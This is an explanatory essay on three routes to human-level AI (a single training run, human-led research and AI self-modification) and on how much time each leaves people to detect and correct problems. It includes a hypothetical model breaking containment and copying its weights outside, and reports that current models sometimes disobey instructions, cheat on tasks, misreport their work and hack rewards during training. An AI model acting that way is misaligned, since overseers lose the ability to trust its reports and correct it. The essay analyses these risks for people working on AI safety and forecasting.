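# Routes to human-level AI and the time each leaves for human oversight

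## What are the three routes, and what is an oversight window?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) can do the intellectual work of a capable person without human help. Researchers and companies often call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). A model might reach that level by learning enough in one long training run. People might develop it by spending years improving the software that builds models. Or AI systems might take over that work and improve themselves.

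The route matters for safety because it affects how much time people have to respond if something goes wrong. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. The group, which includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warns that the window for action may close once such an acceleration begins.

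### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, a computer combines it with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce the answer. A training run sets the weights, which start out random. A program gives the model an example, such as a passage of text that breaks off before its next word, measures how far the model's guess is from the real word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The program repeats this with many more batches of examples. In later stages, the model generates solutions to problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Chan and colleagues note that a run at the leading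 companies can take three months or more.

The training program is part of the codebase, which is all the software that a developer uses to build, train, test and run its models. Engineers can read and edit the codebase line by line, but not the weights, which researchers only partly understand. Training also requires data and compute, which means chips and processing time. Once the weights are set, the developer usually adds a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold might let the model run a program it has written, read the error message and try again. The same model can do noticeably more with a good scaffold than with a poor one.

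### What changes on each route

On the training route, the model's weights change while its code stays essentially the same. The model reaches human-level ability by learning more, either from more data or over a longer training run. People choose the training procedure in advance, but a new ability can appear without anyone inventing anything at that point, and people may not notice it until someone tests for it.

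On the human-led route, people change the code. They find a better learning algorithm, data-filtering method or scaffold, and then train a new model with it. The weights also change, since every new model needs its own training run, but the new model is better because of an idea that a person had and that colleagues could examine before they used it.

The self-modification route begins when AI systems make the changes. A system might rewrite its own scaffold, produce the data for a further round of its own training, or write the training code for its successor. If each improved system is also better at making the next improvement, the process is recursive self-improvement. Self-modification can also stop after one improvement, as when a system cleans up its scaffold to run five per cent faster and then finds nothing else to fix.

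Self-modification can also be spread across many systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that recursive improvement would come from many AI services, each automating some part of AI research and development, and would not need a single agent that rewrites its own mind. He also thought that people could guide and monitor the research from outside its fast inner loop without slowing it down. His proposal still belongs to the self-modification route, because AI systems build the next AI systems, but it gives people many more points at which to check the work.

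Real AI development mixes the three routes. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, while people choose the goals and approve the results. A long training run then uses that code to produce a model. If the model is more capable than expected, the cause could be the extra training, a researcher's idea, an AI-written improvement, or a combination that nobody can fully separate.

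### Why "human-level" is not one line

Companies trying to build AGI define it differently, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists three of their definitions. Microsoft's requires AI to match people at all tasks, Google DeepMind's requires it to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that did nearly all paid work better than the people now doing it, but failed at a simple puzzle, would meet OpenAI's definition but not Microsoft's.

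Forecasters have added their own thresholds, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects. "High-level machine intelligence" can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" matches or beats the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. In most professions, the best professionals perform far better than a typical person, so two forecasters can give very different dates even if they disagree only about definitions.

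A more basic objection is that there is no such thing as the human level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or limit on the time and money each side may spend. On this view, "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition. That seems right for theory, but the phrase is still usable in practice if whoever uses it names the tasks and the people being compared.

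*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, so their total scores are a poor guide to AI systems in late 2026. The uneven results across domains are of more lasting interest. Models of that time did well on tasks that needed knowledge but very badly at storing new long-term memories. A single total can hide such a gap, which may be what stops a system from working alone.

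The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets a far harder test in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He says an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year, all without human intervention. He reasons that groups of people do such things without a smarter being assigning the tasks and keeping the project on course. Tests that use research or office work are easier because somebody has already picked the problem, cut it to a manageable size and decided what would count as a solution.

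By late 2026, models meet that lower bar much of the time. Chan and colleagues report that the best models complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and that on one AI safety problem the models produced better solutions than the experts did. An automated pipeline came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

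The same models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. So models have reached or passed expert level on many bounded intellectual tasks but have not shown that they can carry out a long, open-ended project such as Byrnes's company without people stepping in.

Byrnes's test works poorly as a warning because a company usually needs years to reach a billion dollars in revenue. Anyone who waited for the result would learn about human-level AI long after it had arrived. A set of research tasks provides weaker evidence but takes only days to run.

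### The oversight window

An oversight window is the time between the first sign that would justify action and the point after which people can no longer correct the outcome. It is an interval between two events in the world, and it starts when the sign exists, whether or not anyone has looked. People can't use all of it. They need time to detect the sign, time to decide what to do and time to do it:

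usable time = window − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model for 90 days. From day 20, the partly trained model can break through its containment software, and a test would show this. On day 80, the model gets an opportunity to copy its weights to outside computers, and if it did, nobody could be sure of deleting every copy. The window is therefore 60 days. The next scheduled test is on day 34, so detection takes 14 days. Managers then spend 21 days arguing about whether the result is real and whether it justifies interrupting an expensive run. Engineers need another 10 days to build stronger containment. These delays total 45 days, which leaves 15 usable days. If any step overran by more than that, the fix would come too late.

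If the model learns twice as fast, the same two events fall on days 10 and 40, and the window shrinks to 30 days. If the company's tests, meetings and engineering still take as long as before, the usable time falls to minus 15 days, so the company finishes 15 days late. Testing every day would cut detection to one day and save 13 days, but the company would still finish two days late.

Both ends of the interval are hard to date. People will disagree about which sign justifies stopping a run, and the point of no return may be clear only in hindsight. The window is also different from the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A five-year takeoff leaves almost no window if the first convincing sign comes in the last month, while a much shorter one could leave a useful window if the warning came well before human level and people had already agreed on what they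 would do. The delays can also change. As people do less of the research themselves, Chan and colleagues expect them to lose some of the opportunities and expertise they need to find problems. Detection would then take longer just when progress speeds up.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's formula

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the self-modification route in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965–66). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would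 be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument starts from a machine already far beyond people, so it does not show that a human-level machine would set off the explosion. Good knew of this gap. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would yield an ultraintelligent one. He offered no proof, and much of the later debate about takeoff is about whether something like this claim is true.

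The same paper also describes the other two routes, though people remember this less often. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He thought that until such a machine existed, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines working closely together.

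Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned the idea into a proposal for how to build AI. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), his draft of a chapter published in 2007, uses "seed AI" to mean an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He distinguished two kinds of progress. In a weakly self-improving process, an unchanging improver works on a growing stock of material. In human culture, his example, knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, while the brains that do the work stay much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent.

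Yudkowsky expected the strong kind to develop in stages. In the earliest, the AI is about as useful as an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing their design. Later it improves a handful of its own components. Later still it may take over a significant part of the work, though nearly all the progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. In the last stage before it overtakes the programmers, it makes the same kind of improvements they do, but theirs are better. Development in 2026 looks most like the stage in which AI does much of the work under human direction, with some tasks already past it. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI", so the intelligence had to come from something else first.

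Today's models do not fit the design he had in mind. A seed AI was meant to read its own code and see what to improve, but most of what a current model can do lies in weights that neither people nor models can read in that way. Self-improvement today therefore mostly means changing the code, data and scaffold around the weights and then training again, which takes time and compute.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the discussion a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014) presents it,

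rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and people, and then because the AI would contribute. He called the point where the AI supplies most of the effort the "crossover". He thought recalcitrance might well fall, and concluded that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he did not rule out decades.

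The guide illustrates crossover with Google. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop hardly matters until the product does a large share of the work that goes into the next product, which is why the share of AI research done by AI has become an important number.

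The three routes differ in how effort and recalcitrance change in the formula. During a single training run, effort is close to constant because the procedure and chips stay the same, so a sudden jump in intelligence would require recalcitrance to fall. On the human-led route, effort grows as fast as companies can add researchers and compute, while recalcitrance tends to rise as they use up the easy ideas. Self-modification makes effort depend on the system's own intelligence, so progress speeds up or fades according to how quickly recalcitrance rises in response.

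The formula can't settle which of these will happen, because it is true by definition and neither term has an agreed unit. The guide also finds a weak step in Bostrom's case for a quick transition. He needs either explosive growth before crossover or a crossover that is already close, and he does not show that AI would have either. The formula is useful for locating disagreements. Many people who expect today's language models to lead to superintelligence within a few years think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated research will grow faster. Byrnes also expects a very fast takeoff, for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that once researchers find the right kind, recalcitrance will be so low that AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman with no increase in research effort and no self-improvement, possibly within one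 training run.

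## Could a training run alone carry an AI to human level?

In 2017 a program that began by playing chess at random became far stronger than any human after about four hours of a single training run. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an eight-day run that raised the share of problems a language model solved in a hard school mathematics competition from about one in six to more than three in four. Nobody has published a run that did the same for intellectual work in general. Whether a single run could do so depends on what the model learns from and on whether researchers can find a much better learning method than today's.

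### From imitation to trial and error

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. DeepSeek's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. To predict the next line of a worked solution, a model has to learn some of the mathematics, so pretraining gives it partial skill in almost everything people write about.

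Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents this stage in unusual detail for R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to trial and error, with no human demonstrations of reasoning in between. At each step the training program picked 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and had the model write 16 answers to each. A simple checker compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests. Leaving aside a second reward for correct layout, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. The program then scored each answer against the others in its group:

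score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program shifts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. As the model improves, it occasionally solves questions it had always failed before, so training can improve it further than its first attempts would suggest.

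R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimated cost $202,000, excluding the much larger cost of pretraining. On the hardest of five levels in a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels leveled off early. Nobody taught the model to check its work, but words associated with reconsidering, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

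The engineers may have contributed to that late change, though it looks like a sudden discovery. At step 8,200 they doubled the permitted length of an answer, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. A longer limit leaves more room to reconsider an answer, so it may explain some of the new habit. Even this nearly pure case of the training route included a human decision partway through.

The method also depends on a reliable checker. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each test took too long. Its R1 model scored 49.2% on a benchmark of real software repairs, against 42.0% for the company's ordinary model from the same base. When the team used another AI model to judge how helpful the answers were, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.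 This is reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Later models are much better at software and research, which suggests that developers have learned to check more kinds of work. Business strategy and the choice of a research problem remain much harder to check.

It is also unclear how much of R1-Zero's ability was new. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have considerable potential for complex reasoning. DeepSeek's web data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their reasoning indirectly.

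### Smooth curves and sudden skills

During pretraining, developers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a lot of text. The loss falls smoothly during a run, and larger models reach lower values in a predictable way, but individual skills may not improve as smoothly.

Researchers have disagreed about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument Ganguli and colleagues made the same year, that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning as developers build larger models.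 Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

Their point is easy to see with a test that accepts only a perfect ten-token answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The model was improving all along, but the test could not register the early part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts this in general form. If Z is a model's underlying score at scale s, and a test records only whether Z exceeds a threshold τ, the test measures

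A(s) = P(Z > τ)

which can shoot up even when Z changes gradually.

The way answers are scored explains some of the reported jumps, but not all. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have since found sharp transitions during single training runs, both on continuous measures and inside the network. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split the loss on arithmetic and English text into separate curves for groups of similar examples. It found that breakthroughs on particular groups happen often but don't show in the average loss.

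The most detailed recent evidence comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of small public models with copies saved at many points in training. At each model size they used ten runs, which differed in their random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump happened at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never made it. Larger models made it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

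The researchers traced the leap to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. They took the attention patterns of a few heads from just after the leap and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it. The earlier copy then gained most of the skill, so it already had the rest of what it needed.

These models have at most 410 million parameters (weights), compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's, and copying a number is much simpler than planning a research project. Still, the result gives reason not to infer from a smooth loss curve that a particular skill grows smoothly. A developer who watches only the loss can miss a new ability. The result gives much less support to the idea that general ability could jump suddenly. If a model learns thousands of small skills at random times, their sum rises smoothly. The sum would jump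 only if the model learned many skills at once, or learned one skill on which most of the others depend.

### Board games in an afternoon

Some game-playing programs have gone through the whole human range of skill in a training run. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned at first from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Silver, Hubert and colleagues then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

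AlphaZero's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores many continuations, guided by the network, and ends up with a revised set of move probabilities, π. When the game is over, the rules give the actual result, z. Training changes the weights θ to reduce

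loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term improves the network's prediction of the game's result, the second moves its first guesses towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps its weights from growing too large. A search looks further ahead than a first guess, so it usually finds somewhat better moves. Learning those moves makes the network's next search stronger. Because this training doesn't depend on examples from human players, it can keep improving the network past human level.

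Starting from random weights and the rules, AlphaZero overtook the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two hours, the champion chess program Stockfish in four, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee in eight. It then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. Training was this fast in large part because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. The four hours of chess came to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

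Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the published training curve for one version of AlphaGo Zero to estimate how quickly it passed through the human range at Go, in a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1*. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, its rating rose from 2400, about that of the thousandth-best human player, to 4000, somewhat above that of the best. Greenblatt warned that such a curve can make progress look faster than it is, partly because the model's size may not suit the earlier stages of the run. The final AlphaGo Zero was larger and seems to have needed more computing to reach the same two ratings.

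Board games suit this kind of learning unusually well. A program can simulate the rules exactly and play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Every game ends in a clear result, and the program can always play a copy of itself as an equally strong opponent. Someone learning to run a company gets one attempt every few years, with a result that depends partly on luck, and has no accurate simulator to practise in. Much scientific research falls between the two, since some experiments take minutes and others take years.

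The hours also exclude the time people spent finding the method, and AlphaZero's run was short because researchers already knew which method to use. Computer chess was decades old when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs as a group took many years to cross the human range.

### Byrnes's argument for a single run

Byrnes expects general intelligence to follow the same pattern, in which a long search for the right method is followed by a very fast rise in capability. His argument starts from his view that language models get nearly all of their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but naturally limits them to what people already know. He sees no clear way to make them much better beyond that point.

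Byrnes argues that people do not learn by that kind of imitation. Someone who hears a baffling remark says "huh?" and does not start repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language around them invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not. Byrnes concludes that a more powerful learning algorithm must exist, because the human brain runs one. He expects the essential part of it to be fairly simple, because the genome that specifies the brain is fairly small and people with the same basic brain design that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, science and computers.

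An AI that learned this way would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. For a long time it would be worse than a language model at everything useful, so few people would pay attention to it. To become impressive, it would have to use language and do intellectual work that language models can't do. Byrnes thinks that anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from getting that far. After that, it would need only more training time and some easy improvements, such as a larger network, faster chips and many copies that share what they learn.

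He guesses ("I dunno, maybe") that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, describes millions of person-years of work over the same gap. His estimate in calendar time is zero to two years. At the low end, the first training run to produce an impressive result would also be the first to reach superintelligence, perhaps within the same week.

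He also guesses that training such a system would take less than a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations), and that going from random weights to adult human level would take a couple of weeks. He imagines researchers using something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so ten of them would do about 10²² in two weeks. The figures are consistent with one another, but they are his judgement and rest on opinions about which computations the brain performs. Another commenter on the essay estimated the computing in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 15 times the upper limit of his guess.

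Networks can differ greatly in how efficiently they learn. On one artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues found that a kind of network called MLP-Mixer learned the underlying pattern about ten times better than the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But one artificial task is a very small sample, and a tenfold gain is far short of what Byrnes has in mind.

### Why others expect a slower climb

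No such brain-like method exists yet, as Byrnes agrees. In 2025 he guessed that it was 5 to 25 years away. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but he describes the simulations that support them as toys. His argument is hard to test because he predicts that the new kind of AI will look unimpressive until shortly before it is superhuman, so the lack of any sign of it is not evidence for or against him.

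Another reply is that people usually find a profitable idea early, in a weak form, and then improve it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bases a general case for gradual progress on this pattern, and Greenblatt applies it to the new method. The first version would be inefficient and might need a thousand times as much computation as the brain. Large companies would run it anyway, in data centres they had built for language models. Greenblatt expects that someone with a large cluster would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

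Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Such cases make it plausible that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time. Byrnes relies mainly on the brain as evidence that such an idea remains to be found in AI.

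Another objection, from one commenter, is that the brain might combine, say, 20 separate innovations rather than rely on a "simple core", because evolution works by small steps and a change tends to spread only if it is useful by itself. Researchers who had found half of these innovations might have an AI that was extremely expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest might take years. Byrnes answers that a half-finished version would still be worse than language models, so it would not count as impressive. That could explain why few people would notice it, but it does not show that the remaining innovations would be quick to find.

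Greenblatt also doubts that the last stretch would take little computing. He places a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. From AlphaZero's results he estimates a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing, so going from the first level to the second would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held over the whole range, the factor would be 10 to the power of 5.5 ÷ 1.2, or nearly 40,000. If Byrnes's low estimate of the total computing is right, a large company could still manage 40,000 times a very small run, but a small group could no longer do it unnoticed.

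Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether a new method would start from nothing. Greenblatt thinks developers would mix in imitation of human work to get useful results sooner, as DeepMind did with the first AlphaGo, and that this would make progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks a habit of reflexively copying others would get in the way of understanding. Greenblatt has the stronger practical case, because developers would have strong commercial reasons to try imitation and could drop it if it failed.

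By early 2026, Byrnes acknowledged that language models had become more capable than he would have guessed. He had also stopped saying that they would plateau, and argued instead that they would stay weaker than people in some respects, above all at building new ideas on top of other new ideas over many years.

On the evidence so far, a training run can take an AI past nearly all people at tasks where a program can generate practice and check the results. There is no comparable evidence for long, open-ended work. To reach human level through training alone, today's models would need a dependable way to judge that work, and the route Byrnes describes would need an algorithm that nobody has.

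### Models that keep learning

The weights of a released language model normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can use new information in its context window (the text it can take in at one time) or in notes that its scaffold stores, but adding that information to the weights requires more training.

Byrnes had already described a different arrangement in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). He assumed a system that starts from random weights and learns in one extremely long episode, with no division between training and use. If such a system picked up a new idea in a conversation, it would have to remember the idea and learn when it was useful, and he thought both required changes to the system itself. A commenter replied that AI research was heading the other way. Because of GPT-3, many people had come to believe that a model trained in advance on sufficiently varied material would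 learn how to learn, and could then pick up new tasks without any change to its weights.

Later models support much of that reply, since they can work for hours on an unfamiliar codebase with their weights fixed. Byrnes still has doubts about much longer periods. People developed language, mathematics and technology over thousands of years without anyone giving them new training data. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed off for as long with only a simulated world to explore, would do anything similar, because their discoveries would have to fit in their context windows.

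The obvious remedy is to keep training a model on its own work, but that work has to be filtered. If a model samples answers according to its own probabilities and trains on all of them, the average change to its weights is zero, because it already predicts those answers as well as any model could. New information enters only when something outside the model, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a customer, separates good work from bad. If the filter is poor, mistakes get into the weights and lead to further mistakes. Continual learning therefore depends on reliable checking, as R1-Zero's training did.

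Continual learning would also limit what a safety test can establish. With fixed weights, a developer can test exactly the model that people will use. A system that keeps learning may fail to understand something on the day of the test and work it out later, as Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1*, so its developer would have to keep testing it for as long as people used it.

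## How fast does AI improve when people lead the work?

In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train its language model GPT-2. By early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a model of similar quality, nanochat, for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to this 600-fold saving, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better training data 8. Without the hardware, the saving is about 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than a doubling each year. Most published estimates are much higher, partly because they measure different things.

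### What people change

Researchers can change the architecture, the design of the network. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, use only part of the network for each token and roughly halve training compute. Researchers can also change the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights based on its errors, or choose better data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on far more carefully selected educational pages.

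Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, including the trial and error that produced R1-Zero. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Reasoning models cost more to run, however.

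Work on inference efficiency makes a finished model cheaper to run. One important method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. Engineers also rewrite programs to suit particular chips. This can save a lot at first, but the savings are limited because a chip can be busy at most 100% of the time, and much of the work only offsets the delays that come with larger clusters. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected figures for training runs between 2019 and 2025 and found that they used 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no steady rise.

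### One improvement, from idea to adoption

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves to a series of training runs and advised putting most of any increase in compute into size. They calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. By 2023 the chip company Cerebras had trained a family of models that followed it.

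The earlier advice was wrong because Kaplan's models were small, his group left some of the weights out of the count, and it used the same warm-up period for every run (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction cut the compute needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of 3.7. Their estimate assumes that developers had been following the old advice, which is unclear for many models.

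The new rule changed only the balance between two quantities, and anyone could understand it in a few minutes. Most of the delay came from gathering the evidence. When people lead the work, that delay also gives colleagues and competitors time to anticipate the change.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

The usual measure of software progress is how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this amount halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, this was a 22,000-fold improvement.

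A newer estimate puts the halving time at about 4.5 months. It comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A benchmark (a standard test) soon becomes too easy for new models, so they combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

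The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. To separate better software from more compute, the group assumed that

C = k·log F + b

where F is the training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in one family share the same recipe, so b is constant within the family and the differences between its members give k. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. A sixfold yearly gain is a doubling roughly every four and a half months, the figure that Chan and colleagues use as the starting pace for their model of an intelligence explosion.

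The weak point is k, because only three model families had enough data to estimate it. All three are versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. The first two give yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, and the third gives 20 times. Ho and colleagues do not know why the third differs so much. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50, or a doubling about every two months. The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one.

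Anson Ho, who led both studies, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that his best guess for the gain is about 10 times a year, including post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and says his answer might change from day to day.

Higher figures usually measure a different kind of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute later developers need to reach an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the post objected that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produced most of the result. If a company uses far more compute than necessary to reach a new level, the next company to reach it will seem to have improved its methods more than it has. The higher figure may still accurately describe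 how soon others can copy a new ability, but it overstates how fast the best methods improve.

### How fast a given score becomes cheaper

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, which companies often keep secret. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

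Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of matching that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is below fivefold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the price falls fastest at first because companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors catch up. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

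Prices also reflect profit margins, hardware costs and subsidies. One reader of the 2026 article pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so prices may have fallen partly because companies are selling below cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reduces these problems by considering only open models, where competition keeps margins down, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement is about 3 times a year.

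Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of that. A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, because after everyone uses it, small models improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher lets a smaller student reach the same score. If a developer once needed a student with 100 billion weights and now needs only 40 billion, the price of reaching that score falls even though the distillation method is the same.

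The 13-fold figure is therefore a better measure of how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper than of how quickly new abilities appear. It also applies to answering a test question. Real work can involve retries, checks and a person's approval, and the cost of those may fall more slowly. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at leading companies, so the latest prices no longer measure human-led progress alone.

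### Old ideas that pay more at larger scale

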